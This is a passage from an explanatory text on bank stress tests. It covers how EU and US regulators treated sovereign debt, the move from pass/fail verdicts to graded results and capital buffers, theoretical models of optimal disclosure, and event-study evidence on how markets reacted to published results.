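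Estimates of the losses from a sovereign default were limited by the published data. In 2010 several German banks did not publish their holdings with their results, and CEBS let banks subtract short positions (bets on a fall in price) from the trading-book figures they reported. This may be why Blundell-Wignall and Slovik calculated a trading loss of €26 billion when CEBS had found €39 billion. The 2011 figures were more detailed but still confusing. The Reserve Bank of Australia's table shows Greek banks holding €48 billion of their government's debt, while the EBA's percentages imply about €66 billion because they use a different measure that includes loans. An analyst who assumed a 50% loss would get €24 billion from the first figure and €33 billion from the second.

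A spreadsheet of bond holdings also leaves out the indirect effects a default might have, such as lenders cutting off funding to banks in other countries or firms in the defaulting country failing. The EBA itself warned that these effects could be more significant than the direct losses. Analysts who found a capital shortfall also couldn't order the bank to fill it, as a supervisor can. They could only advise clients to sell, and no public money was available for banks that failed their tests.

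So publishing the holdings informed investors but did little to reassure them. In October 2011, as Dexia was collapsing, Andrea Enria told a committee of the European Parliament that "we did not manage to reassure markets on the solidity of European banks". He blamed especially the treatment of government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. Failing to persuade investors is not quite the same as getting the results wrong, but the EBA was already changing its method. Jenkins (2011) reported in the Financial Times that week that it had begun to model a large write-down of all the weaker euro-area governments' debt, which could reveal shortfalls of up to €200 billion. In its capital exercise that December, the EBA valued government bonds at market prices.

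### How EU tests treat government debt now

Accounting categories still matter in today's tests, though less than they did. Under the method in the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2024), banks fully revalue the bonds they carry at market value, in both the banking book and the trading book. EU rules now normally make banks deduct from their capital any losses on bonds in the category that replaced the one Dexia used. Bonds that banks record at cost still go through the credit-risk part of the test, which counts only expected losses from default, however far prices fall. The results in the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025) show how much government debt banks hold in each category and how much they would lose on the bonds they revalue.

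The adverse scenario raises governments' borrowing costs but still does not assume that a member state defaults. De Groen (2016), in *The EBA EU-wide Stress Test 2016*, found that the damage to a bank in that year's test depended more on its bad loans and its lending to governments and companies than on economic growth. He concluded that the tests mainly respond to risks that have already materialised.

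## Pass or fail, or a graded result

In 2016, for the first time, the EBA ran a stress test without giving any bank a pass or a fail. It still published each bank's capital ratio, and supervisors still used the results to decide how much capital each bank should hold.

A stress test can produce a verdict, a number and a consequence for the bank, and a regulator can change one of these while keeping the others. Suppose the hurdle is a capital ratio of 5.5% and a bank ends the scenario at 5.4%. The verdict is a fail, though the bank's ratio was close to the hurdle. The consequence could be an order to raise capital, a ban on dividends or just a conversation with the supervisor.

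Arguments about pass/fail tests often confuse the verdict with the consequences regulators attach to it. Critics complain, for example, of cliff edges, where a tiny difference in a bank's ratio makes a large difference to what happens to it. If the cliff edge exists because investors flee any bank that fails, the regulator can remove it by not giving a verdict. But if a bank loses its dividend for missing the hurdle by 0.1 points, the cliff edge remains even if the regulator stops using the word "fail".

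### When a verdict is enough

In Blackwell's sense a capital ratio is more informative than a verdict, so an investor acting alone can only gain from seeing it. But investors in a bank also have to guess what other investors will do. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a regulator that has to take this into account. Let θ be the bank's strength and A the share of investors who put money in. The bank defaults if

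A ≤ 1 − θ.

A bank with a θ of 0.6 therefore needs money from more than 40% of investors. A bank at 0 or below defaults even if everyone invests, and a bank above 1 survives even if nobody does. The regulator can find out θ, and it commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. Each investor has only some private information about θ. Because the regulator doesn't trust investors to stay calm, it judges each rule by the most damaging behaviour that would still be rational for them.

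By this standard, publishing θ works badly, because only banks with θ above 1 are safe. If everyone knows that a bank's θ is 0.6, an investor who expects all the others to refuse will refuse too, and if all the investors expect this, they will all refuse.

A pass that covers a range of banks protects more of them. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2, and investors have no private information and need to be 60% sure that the bank will survive. If the regulator passes every bank above 1/3, the chance that a passing bank is above 1 is 1 / (2 − 1/3), or 60%. Each investor will then invest even if they expect everyone else to refuse. They therefore all invest, and the banks between 1/3 and 1 survive as well.

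When investors do have private information, the regulator can also use a chain reaction. Some investors have such good news about the bank that they will invest whatever the others do. Slightly less optimistic investors can count on that money, so they invest too, and so on.

Inostroza and Pavan's main result is that the best rule makes all investors act alike, even though their beliefs may still differ. After a pass, everyone invests and knows that everyone else will. But they don't know whether the others think the bank could survive without other investors or are relying on one another to invest.

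The proof starts with any disclosure rule and works out which banks would survive under it in the worst case. The regulator then adds to its announcement whether each bank would survive. Hearing that a bank would survive rules out only cases where investors would have lost money, so each investor is at least as willing to invest as before. Investors who hear that a bank would default stay away and avoid a loss. The same banks therefore survive, and no investor is worse off.

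The regulator may not need to announce anything else. A plain pass or fail is enough if good private news is always relatively more common at stronger banks. More exactly, for any two pieces of news x′ and x″, where x″ is the better one, the ratio

p(x″ | θ) / p(x′ | θ)

must never fall as θ rises. Under this condition, no announcement can change the order of investors from most to least optimistic, and extra detail cannot save any more banks.

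Inostroza and Pavan also give an example where the condition fails and a pass-or-fail result is not enough. Again θ is between −1 and 2, but investors now need to be about 52% sure, and good news is more common at some weak banks than at some stronger ones. If the regulator passes every bank above 0, every investor is only 50% sure that a passing bank is above 1, so in the worst case nobody invests.

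The regulator can solve this by also announcing whether a passing bank is in the middle of the range, between 5/6 and 7/6. If the bank is outside the middle, investors with good news are 53% sure that it is above 1, and they invest regardless. Those with bad news can count on that money, which makes them at least 73% sure that the bank will survive. If the bank is in the middle, investors with bad news are the more optimistic ones and start the chain reaction. Every bank above 0 then survives.

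An earlier version of the paper, Pavan and Inostroza's *Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing* (2021), opens by quoting Piers Haben, an EBA director, who said in 2016, "We need to move away from simple pass/fail policies." It argues that such policies might be optimal, and that critics who wanted more detail from the European tests might be wrong. But the model assumes that investors trust the regulator to follow its rule, and a lack of trust was a large part of the problem in 2010 and 2011. The model also lets investors choose only whether to invest, while real investors choose how much to invest and at what price, and a capital ratio helps them with both.

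### Why a weaker bank might pass when a stronger one fails

The best pass/fail rule sometimes fails banks that are stronger than others it passes. Suppose investors must be 60% sure a bank will survive before they invest, and have very precise private information. If the regulator passes every bank with a strength between 0.3 and 0.5, investors in a bank at 0.4 know roughly how strong it is and know that the others know. Refusing to invest can then be self-fulfilling again, as it was when the regulator published θ.

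In this case Inostroza and Pavan find that the regulator can pass nearly every bank above 0.6, but below that it should alternate between passing and failing narrow bands of banks. When a bank passes, investors can't be sure which band it is in, or which band other investors think it is in. The regulator saves more banks this way, though some that fail are stronger than some that pass.

A simple cut-off is best if, in addition, the regulator gains sufficiently more from saving a stronger bank than a weaker one and investors' private information is too vague for them to easily rule out a hopeless bank. If there were only one investor, who also wanted the bank to survive, the regulator could pass every bank above 0.

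A supervisor could hardly defend alternating passing and failing bands in public, and a bank in a failing band could pass by making itself slightly weaker. The result is more useful as a warning about how much harm precise information can do when a bank depends on many nervous investors.

### Three grades for banks that know their own strength

Goldstein and Leitner find a use for more grades because the bank in their model also makes a decision. It can sell its asset to guarantee itself at least 1 in cash, but a strong bank that knows its own strength will refuse a low price. If the regulator gives all strong banks the same high grade, the price must be high enough for the strongest to accept, which leaves less to support weak banks.

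An example with invented numbers shows the cost. Of 100 banks, 30 have assets worth 1.4 on average, 20 worth 1.2, 20 worth 0.8, 10 worth 0.6 and 20 worth 0.4. As in the earlier example, luck can add or subtract up to 0.8, but a bank that ends below 1 now loses a benefit of 0.8. A bank worth 1.4 has a 25% chance of ending below 1, so the lowest price it accepts is 1.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2. The same calculation gives 0.9 for a bank worth 1.2, but no strong bank sells for less than 1, so its lowest price is 1.

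The regulator does best with these three grades:

| Grade | Banks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 worth 1.4 and 10 worth 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 20 worth 1.2 and 20 worth 0.8 | 1 |
| Bottom | 20 worth 0.4 | no sale |

Each price is the average value of the banks in that grade, so investors break even. The next table compares these grades with other policies.

| What the regulator publishes | Banks certain to have at least 1 |
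|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Every bank's value | 50 |
| Two grades, with all 50 strong banks and 15 of those worth 0.8 in the higher one | 65 |
| The three grades above | 80 |
| Three grades in order of strength | 70 |

Oddly, the best policy gives banks worth 0.6 a higher grade than banks worth 0.8. Raising a bank worth 0.8 to the top price takes 0.4, twice the 0.2 needed to raise it to the middle price. Raising a bank worth 0.6 to the top price takes 0.6, only 1.5 times the 0.4 needed to raise it to the middle price. If the regulator filled the top grade with banks worth 0.8 first, it could protect only 77 banks.

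Under this policy, a bank worth 0.8 would gain by throwing away some of its assets. Goldstein and Leitner show that if banks can do this, and the regulator must treat identical banks alike, a stronger bank can't get a lower grade than a weaker one. In the example, only the banks worth 1.4 then get the top grade, and the banks worth 1.2 and 0.8 share the middle one. These two grades protect 70 banks, and the other 30 get the lowest grade.

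The number of grades differs between the two models because they involve different decisions. Inostroza and Pavan's investors only choose whether to fund a bank, so two grades are usually enough. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, strong banks can differ in the lowest price they will accept, and each of these prices may need its own grade, plus one more for banks that cannot sell.

### How Europe dropped the pass mark

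The EBA's *2016 EU-wide stress test* (2016) explains why it removed the hurdle. The 2011 and 2014 tests were meant to find capital shortfalls and have banks fill them immediately. By 2016, after five years of raising capital, banks had an average capital ratio above 13%, and the EBA considered a crisis test less relevant. Supervisors would use the results to judge banks' capital plans, and investors could draw their own conclusions from the ratios. The EBA published more than 16,000 data points for each bank (*EU-wide stress testing 2016*, 2016).

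This reasoning fits Inostroza and Pavan's model better than Haben's remark suggests. Publishing a ratio poses little danger to a bank that would survive without new investors. The danger is to vulnerable banks such as Monte dei Paschi di Siena, Italy's third-largest bank, which ended the 2016 test's scenario with negative capital. Anyone could interpret that result without a hurdle. The bank tried and failed to raise €5 billion from investors, and the state rescued it in 2017. But investors had worried about its bad loans long before the test, so it is hard to say how much harm the published figure did.

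The consequences of the test also became less abrupt. Supervisors first consider what a bank could realistically do in a recession, such as cut its dividend. They can then set "capital guidance", the extra capital they expect the bank to hold above its binding requirements and buffers. EBA (2016) explained that missing the guidance would not trigger the automatic limits on dividends and other payouts that apply when a bank misses its buffers.

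The results became harder to interpret. GlobalCapital complained in *Stress tests are too relaxed* that there was no threshold and that investors would struggle to relate the results to supervisors' requirements. Suppose one bank is required to hold 7% and another 9%, and both end the scenario at 8%. Their published ratios are the same, but only the second falls short of its requirement.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the EBA's reports left out these requirements. EBA staff had proposed including them, but the Board of Supervisors, which represents the national authorities, refused. The auditors looked up the requirements for eight banks in the 2016 test and found that the banks would have breached even their minimums under stress. The EBA had concluded that year that the banking system was resilient. In the 2018 test, by the auditors'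 count, no bank would have breached its minimum, but nine would have breached their buffers.

Removing the hurdle spared national supervisors the embarrassment of announcing that one of their banks had failed, and the board's refusal suggests that some of them valued this. Andrea Enria, who chaired the EBA at the time, thought the results had limited value however much data the EBA published. The European Court of Auditors reports that he blamed the contrast between transparent results and opaque supervisory decisions. Since 2020 the ECB has disclosed more of these decisions by publishing the binding extra requirements it sets for individual banks, though not its guidance.

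Without an official verdict, banks can choose a flattering comparison. Za and Koranyi reported that Deutsche Bank's capital ratio under stress was 10.2% in 2025, below the average but better than its 8.1% in 2023. The ECB also tested 45 smaller euro-area banks in 2025 and sorted them into buckets, which work like grades. Bank of Cyprus announced that it was in the best bucket on three measures, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025). On one of these measures, the best bucket was for banks whose capital ratio fell by less than three percentage points. Buckets are easier to understand than thousands of data points, but they separate a bank whose ratio falls by 2.9 points from one whose ratio falls by 3.1.

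### From objections to buffers in the United States

From 2011, the Federal Reserve combined its stress test with a yearly review of large banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks. It could object to a plan if the bank's capital would fall below a required minimum under stress. It could also make a qualitative objection if it thought the bank's data, models or risk controls were poor, even if the bank had plenty of capital. Either objection was public and restricted the bank's payouts.

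In 2014 Citigroup stayed above every capital minimum, but the Fed objected to its plan, partly because it doubted that the bank could project losses across its global business. Deutsche Bank's main American subsidiary received a qualitative objection in 2018. A bank could therefore fail because it had too little capital or because it was badly run, and investors had to read the Fed's explanation to find out which.

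Qualitative objections gave managers a strong reason to fix weak systems and revealed problems that a capital ratio would miss. Banks complained that they could not tell in advance what standard they had to meet. In 2019 the Fed stopped using these objections for most banks, saying their capital planning had improved, and kept them temporarily for a few that were newer to the process. Examiners still check banks' planning, but their findings are mostly confidential, so ending the objections deprived investors of some information as well as removing a source of alarm.

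The pass-or-fail decision on capital had also become less strict in practice. A bank that learned its plan would fail could submit a smaller one before the Fed published its decision. In 2018, when Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley fell short, the Fed gave them conditional approval and let them keep paying out about as much as in recent years. It explained that a change in tax law had temporarily reduced their capital. That may have been a fair reason, but the exception also shows how a regulator can be drawn into leniency when even a small shortfall means failing a bank.

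In 2020 the Fed replaced the pass-or-fail verdict on capital with the stress capital buffer. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 11% to 7.5% in the scenario, and it plans four quarters of dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3.5-point fall plus the 0.5% for dividends, or 4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8.5%, or more for the largest banks, which face a surcharge. If the bank's actual ratio later drops below 8.5%, it faces limits on its payouts that tighten in steps as the ratio falls.

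| Actual capital ratio | Largest payout, as a share of recent income |
|---|---|
| Above 8.5% | no limit from this rule |
| 7.5% to 8.5% | 60% |
| 6.5% to 7.5% | 40% |
| 5.5% to 6.5% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.5% | nothing |

The steps are still abrupt, especially the first, but a bank can anticipate them and hold some extra capital to avoid them. It also no longer needs the Fed to approve its whole plan on one day each year.

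The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%, so a bank whose capital ratio barely falls gets the same buffer as one whose fall and dividends add up to 2.5 points. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, voted against the rule because she expected it to let large banks reduce their capital.

The buffer also gave banks a reason to contest small changes in their projected losses. When banks could only pass or fail, one far above the hurdle had little reason to care about a slightly harsher scenario. Now any bank whose buffer is above the 2.5% floor needs more capital if its projected losses rise. For a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, a tenth of a percentage point is $700 million of capital. In 2024 Goldman Sachs asked the Fed to reconsider its buffer and got it reduced from 6.4% to 6.2%.

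### What the latest tests publish

In its latest completed test, EBA (2025) published detailed results for 64 banks, including their starting figures and their projections under the baseline and adverse scenarios. In the adverse scenario, their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to 12%. The Federal Reserve's 2026 results show how far the capital ratio of each of 32 banks would fall and how much the banks would lose on each type of loan. Neither exercise gave banks an official pass or fail, though readers of the American results can easily compare the ratios with the 4.5% minimum. The table shows how verdicts, published figures and consequences have changed.

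| Test | Verdict on each bank | Figures for each bank | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | Shortfall or none | Losses and shortfall | Raise capital within six months |
| EU, 2011 | Pass or fail | Capital ratios and holdings of government debt | Fill the shortfall |
| US, 2014 | Objection or none | Capital ratios and losses | Limits on payouts |
| EU, 2025 | None | Capital ratios and detailed projections | Input to requirements and guidance |
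| US, 2026 | None | Capital ratios and losses | None that year, because the Fed had frozen the buffers |

None of these regulators published only a verdict, so none of them tried the plain pass/fail test that Inostroza and Pavan's model supports.

The EBA's 2027 test will again have no hurdle. The EBA has cut the data that banks must submit by more than 55% and added a section on climate risk (EBA, 2026). Unlike in 2011, capital that banks raise after the test's starting date will not count towards their results. Under the draft, banks will report what they raise from January to March in a separate public table.

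## What market prices show about the information in the results

If a bank's stress test results contain new information, its share price should move when the regulator publishes them. Economists have looked for such movements after the American and European tests since 2009. They have reached findings that seem to conflict, partly because they measure the movements differently.

### How to measure a reaction

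An event study estimates how much of a share's price change came from a particular announcement. The researcher uses past data to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and then calculates its abnormal return, the part of the change that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M).

R is the share's return, M is the return on a market index, a is the share's usual return when the index does not move, and b, known as beta, is how strongly the share normally responds to the index.

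Suppose a bank has an a of zero and a beta of 1.5. On the day after its stress test results, the index falls by 2% and the bank's shares fall by 1%. The formula predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is −1% − (−3%) = +2%. The results were apparently good news, even though the shares fell. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, called the event window, to allow for leaks and slow reactions. A longer window captures more of these, but also more unrelated news.

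The same method works for credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. Their price, the spread, is a yearly percentage of the sum insured, and it falls when default looks less likely.

An abnormal return measures how much the results surprised investors. If investors expect a capital shortfall of $10 billion and the regulator announces $5 billion, the bank's shares should rise even though it failed the test. If they expect $5 billion, the shares should not move.

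### What investors knew in 2009

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied how the shares of the 18 publicly traded firms in the SCAP moved in three-day windows around four events. Nine of the firms turned out to have capital shortfalls. Neither the announcement of the test nor the publication of its method had a consistent effect on the shares. They reacted most on 23–25 February, when the Treasury gave details of its capital programme and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. The nine firms that later had shortfalls gained 25% more on average than the study's formula predicted, and the other nine gained 2% more. This news mattered mainly to firms that might need capital, so investors seem to have known which firms those were ten weeks before the Fed named them.

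When the results came out in May, the nine firms with shortfalls had an average abnormal return of 13%, perhaps because investors had feared worse. The combined shortfall was $75 billion, while most forecasts had been between $100 billion and $200 billion.

To check this explanation, Peristiani and colleagues used each firm's February reaction as a stand-in for the shortfall investors had expected. They reasoned that investors had worried most about the firms that gained most from Bernanke's reassurance. Among firms with the same February reaction, abnormal returns were about 1.1 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1% of assets in the shortfall. Without the adjustment for expectations, the size of the shortfall seemed not to matter. Peristiani and colleagues conclude that investors had worked out which firms were short of capital but not by how much.

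One weakness is that each firm's beta was estimated from data for July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis. Suppose a weak bank's beta was 1.2 then and 2.5 in 2009. If the index rises by 8%, the bank's shares should rise by 20%, but the old beta predicts only 9.6%. The bank then appears to have an abnormal return of 10.4% even though there has been no news about it. Some of the gains in both February and May could be errors of this kind.

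Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014) used more recent data to estimate the betas in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*. A revised version covers the American tests up to 2015. The table compares the two studies' average abnormal returns for 2009.

| Event and group of firms | Peristiani and colleagues | Neretina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| February clarification, firms with shortfalls | +24.6% | +31.6% |
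| February clarification, other firms | +1.9% | +10.7% |
| May results, firms with shortfalls | +12.8% | +17.3% |
| May results, other firms | +3.1% | +11.3% |

Neretina and colleagues find larger returns after the results, yet they conclude that the results had no statistically significant effect on share prices. This is because they correct for clustering. All the firms reacted on the same days and to much of the same general news, so 18 firms do not provide 18 independent pieces of evidence. If each firm's return has a standard deviation of s and any two firms' returns have a correlation of c, the standard error of the average for n firms is

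s × √((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n).

Suppose s is 12%. If the returns are independent, the standard error for 18 firms is 2.8%, so the 14% average that Neretina and colleagues found for all the firms is five standard errors from zero. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is 8.7%, so the same average is 1.6 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance.

The correction shows that the evidence for a general rise is weak, but it does not show that the results had no effect. It weakens the finding about shortfall size less, because news that lifted all bank shares equally would not explain why firms with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. That finding still depends on only 18 firms and an indirect measure of what investors expected.

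### Why an average can hide the news

Averaging returns across banks can also hide a reaction. Suppose a test reveals that one bank is stronger than investors thought and another is weaker, and their abnormal returns are +4% and −4%. The average is zero, the same as it would be if investors had learned nothing.

Under Bayes' rule, a test cannot on average make a rational audience more optimistic, so good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many tests, however informative the tests are. If bank shares keep rising when results come out, investors may have been too pessimistic beforehand, or the results may have made them less uncertain about banks in general.

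Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, avoid this problem by averaging absolute returns, which ignore whether a price rose or fell. In the two-bank example, this average is 4%. Share prices always move a little, even without news, so Flannery and colleagues compare the average with its level over the preceding months.

One study covers nine dates from 2009 to 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published results, using three-day windows. Its sample has 17 to 23 tested firms, depending on the date, and 39 to 53 untested firms with more than $10 billion in assets. The tested firms' abnormal returns averaged 0.87%, and the average was positive on some dates and negative on others. The average size of these returns, whether positive or negative, was 2.75%. By this second measure, returns were larger than usual on all nine dates,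 and significantly so on seven. Trading volume followed the same pattern, which suggests that investors were revising their opinions. The reaction was strongest for riskier firms and those with more debt.

Shares of untested banks reacted too, with an average absolute return of 2.38%. The reaction was stronger for banks whose shares usually moved with those of the tested firms, but no stronger for the larger untested banks, which were the most likely to face a test in future. Investors therefore seem to have learned something about the banking industry, not just about how the Fed would treat certain firms.

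Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that tests typically raised the tested banks' returns. The effect was large for the American test of 2009 and shrank in later American tests. Neretina and colleagues also found only small average share reactions after 2009, some up and some down. One would expect the average reaction to shrink towards zero once investors stopped being too pessimistic. Flannery and colleagues' figures suggest that the later tests still helped investors tell banks apart.

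### How a discredited test could inform investors

*Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) found that investors treated the results of the 2011 European stress test as relevant news and had not been able to predict them. But the test passed Dexia three months before the bank's rescue, and the head of the EBA admitted that it had failed to reassure markets.

The EBA had published some 3,400 data points for each of the 90 banks, and Petrella and Resti wanted to know which of these mattered to investors. Investors might have cared only about the additional detail on each bank's existing loans and securities (the "zoom" hypothesis), or they might also have cared about the simulated losses (the "stress" hypothesis). Bianchi reports in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work* that the two compared tested and untested banks in a sample of 96 and found support for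 both hypotheses. This matters for disclosure policy because, if only the data on existing loans and securities had moved prices, regulators could have published those data and kept the simulation for private talks with the banks.

Candelon and Sy found that the 2011 test was the only EU-wide one to cause a significant negative market reaction. This is compatible with Petrella and Resti's result, because bad news also gives investors information. But how could investors learn from a test that was so wrong about some of the banks?

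A price reaction shows that the results contained news, but it doesn't show that they were accurate. Suppose a regulator's models predict only half of every bank's true losses. Two banks start with capital ratios of 10%, and the minimum to pass is 5%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Published fall in capital ratio | 2 points | 4 points |
| Published ratio after stress | 8% | 6% |
| True fall | 4 points | 8 points |
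| True ratio after stress | 6% | 2% |

Both banks pass, although Bank B should have failed. But investors who know that the regulator halves losses can double the reported losses and learn as much as they would from an accurate test. Even investors who don't know how lenient the regulator is can see that Bank B is more exposed than Bank A. If they had believed the opposite, Bank B's shares should fall on the day it passes.

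This works only if the test understates all banks' losses in a similar way. If it leaves out a risk altogether, as the 2011 test left out the loss of funding that brought down Dexia, investors cannot recover the missing losses from the published ratio, though they may be able to estimate them from the other data. Petrella and Resti found, for instance, that share prices responded to proxies for liquidity risk. The share price reaction was also related to holdings of government debt, which had dominated the public argument about the test, but this relationship disappeared when they controlled for other variables. Investors may already have known roughly which banks held the debt, or those banks may have had other weaknesses that mattered more.

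Flannery and colleagues describe a study by Atif Ellahie which found that the 2011 results helped investors distinguish strong banks from weak ones but increased uncertainty more broadly. Neretina and colleagues cite research by Alves and others which found that bank shares became less volatile after the 2010 results and more volatile after the 2011 results. The 2011 test may therefore have been more informative than the 2010 test but less reassuring.

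Candelon and Sy suggest that a test's governance can matter more to shareholders than its hurdle or how much data it publishes. The history of the European tests makes this plausible, but comparing a handful of tests cannot establish it, because they also differed in their scenarios, timing and the public money available.

Later European tests also moved prices. The 2016 and 2018 tests did so even though they had no pass mark, so investors evidently did not need an official verdict to react. Georgescu, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Do stress tests matter?*, studied the ECB's 2014 review and the 2016 test, and found that share prices and default-swap spreads tended to react more strongly for banks that had done worse. Georgoutsos and Moratis (2020), in *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests*, judge the 2018 test more informative than the 2016 one.

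Market prices responded to stress test results that depended on banks' modelling choices as well as on the quality of their loans. Niepmann and Stebunovs show in *Modeling Your Stress Away* that banks changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 tests in ways that smoothed their projected credit losses. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario made the changes that reduced losses most. These changes help to explain why the market's reaction to the 2016 results differed from bank to bank.

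### Separating news about dividends from news about strength

A good stress test result can raise a bank's share price for two reasons. It may show that the bank is safer than investors thought, or it may mean that the regulator will let the bank pay shareholders more. Only the first reason would reassure depositors and other lenders. A larger dividend may even leave them worse off, because it reduces the capital that protects them.

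Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, separate the two by using the way the Federal Reserve published its results. From 2013 to 2019, it did so in two stages, about a week apart. In the first, it calculated each bank's capital under stress, assuming that the bank's payouts would stay close to the previous year's, and took no action. In the second, it used the bank's new plan for dividends and share buybacks, and could object to that plan.

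Guerrieri and Modugno studied up to 25 American banks. The Fed usually published the results at 4:30 p.m., half an hour after the stock market closed, so they could compare the closing price with the next morning's opening price, leaving little time for other news to affect it. They measured the surprise in the first stage as the change in a bank's lowest capital ratio under stress since the previous year's test.

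When this ratio was one percentage point higher, the bank's shares rose by about 0.22% overnight and its default-swap spread fell by about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The fall in the spread is more informative because lenders gain nothing from dividends. In the second stage, a bank whose plan the Fed rejected lost about 2.1% of its share value, as shareholders lost some of their expected payouts. Its spread did not move significantly, apparently because lenders had learned what they needed the week before.

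There is therefore fairly good evidence that lenders learned something about banks' strength from the tests, but the effect is very small. A fall of 0.4 basis points saves someone insuring $10 million of a bank's debt about $400 a year. The effect may be small partly because American banks were well capitalised in those years and few lenders expected them to default. Last year's ratio is also only a rough guide to what investors expected this year, and errors in measuring the surprise tend to make its effect look smaller than it is.

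More recent price movements show how much shareholders care about payouts. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank Shares Rise Across the Industry on Fed News*, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley gained more than 2% on average when the Fed said it would make its results less volatile and its models more transparent. The statement contained no information about any bank's loans. After the 2025 results, Terris and Shah (2025) reported that American banks expected their capital requirements to fall by a median of half a percentage point, and that none expected an increase. If bank shares rise after results like these, investors may think the banks are safer, or may only expect larger payouts.

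### When investors can guess the result

Banks with high projected losses in the 2013 American stress tests tended to have high projected losses in 2014 too. If investors can predict a bank's result from the previous year's, its share price should hardly move when the new result comes out.

A stress test can be useful even if share prices don't react to it. Suppose a regulator's first test reveals that a bank is weak, and the bank's shares fall by 10%. A second test shows that the bank is just as weak, and its shares don't move. An event study of the second test would detect no new information, even though investors are pricing the bank correctly because of the first. If the regulator stopped testing, investors might no longer price the bank correctly, because they wouldn't know whether it had improved.

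A lack of price reaction is therefore hard to interpret. Investors may have already known the result, not believed it, or believed it but thought it irrelevant, for example because the scenario seemed very unlikely. To tell these apart, a researcher needs some record of what investors expected beforehand, such as analysts' forecasts of each bank's result.

Regulators can also make the consequences of a test more predictable. In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years (Federal Reserve Board, 2025). Suppose a bank's capital ratio fell by three percentage points in last year's test and investors expect it to fall by two this year, for an average of 2.5. If it falls by only one, the average is 2, so a one-point surprise in the test changes the average by only half a point. Share prices should then react less to the results, even if the test reveals just as much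 about the bank.

### Other news and government support

Even a three-day window around the release of stress test results can include a more important event. The day after the Fed published its first-stage results in 2016, news came that Britain had voted to leave the European Union, and bank shares fell sharply. Guerrieri and Modugno dropped that year from their first-stage analysis. The European results of July 2011 came out during a sovereign debt crisis, and six days later euro-area leaders agreed to impose losses on Greece's private creditors. A window of more than a few days would also capture the effect of that agreement.

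For the SCAP, Flannery and colleagues' usual comparison period ran from November 2008 to April 2009. Bank shares were so volatile in those months that the reaction to the results often doesn't stand out, so they repeated the calculation using the months after the test instead.

Expected government support can make default-swap spreads in particular react less to test results. Suppose a test reveals that a bank's yearly chance of failing is 2%, not 1% as investors had thought, and that its creditors would lose 60% of their money if it failed. If investors expect no government support, the fair spread rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. If they think the government would rescue the creditors nine times out of ten, it rises from 0.06% to 0.12%, a tenth as much.

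Flannery and colleagues found that the American results had little effect on credit default swap spreads except in 2009. They suggest that investors considered the scenarios very unlikely, but spreads would also have moved little if investors believed the government would protect the largest banks' creditors.

In 2009 investors were also learning what the government intended to do. Peristiani and colleagues found a larger market reaction in February, before the Fed had published any loss estimates, than to the results in May. Default-swap spreads for the firms with shortfalls also fell in February, by 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points relative to those for the other firms. Peristiani and colleagues take this as a sign that Bernanke had reassured lenders about nationalisation, because the terms of the Treasury's capital mattered mostly to shareholders. Neretina and colleagues, who used a different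 type of default-swap contract, found no significant change in February. After the May results, Peristiani and colleagues found that spreads fell for firms with shortfalls, while Neretina and colleagues found a significant fall only for firms without them.

Georgescu and colleagues report some evidence that the European results of 2014 and 2016 also affected governments' borrowing costs. That would make sense if investors expected governments to pay for weak banks, since the results would then change their estimates of future government spending.

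### Whether banks became easier to understand

Credit ratings also offer evidence on whether tests make banks less opaque, because rating agencies should disagree less about a bank when they have better information about it. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* studies the American and European tests from 2009 to 2019 and finds that the agencies' ratings differed less after the American results came out. Unlike share price reactions, this measure does not depend on what investors expected on a particular day. But agencies might also agree more because they all rely on the regulator's figures, in which case they could all make the same mistake.

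The economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra suggested in 2014 that official results could also discourage investors from doing their own research. Flannery and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. After the Fed began publishing stress test results, more stock analysts covered the tested firms, and analysts' earnings forecasts were about as accurate as before and differed from one another about as much.

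They also checked for the Hirshleifer effect, in which disclosure stops banks from sharing risk. If the effect were strong, tested banks should have borrowed less from other banks and lent less to them after the results became public, but they did not. This is some evidence against the prediction in Goldstein and Leitner's model that publishing results in calm times destroys insurance between banks. But the model predicts harm when the results show that some banks are below a critical level. Few American banks failed a test between 2011 and 2015, so the results seldom gave other banks a reason to avoid a tested bank.

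## Restoring credibility after discredited tests

A stress test is credible to the extent that people believe a bad bank would fail it. When a bank that passed turns out to be bad, people lose trust in both the bank and the regulator, so later passes reassure them less.

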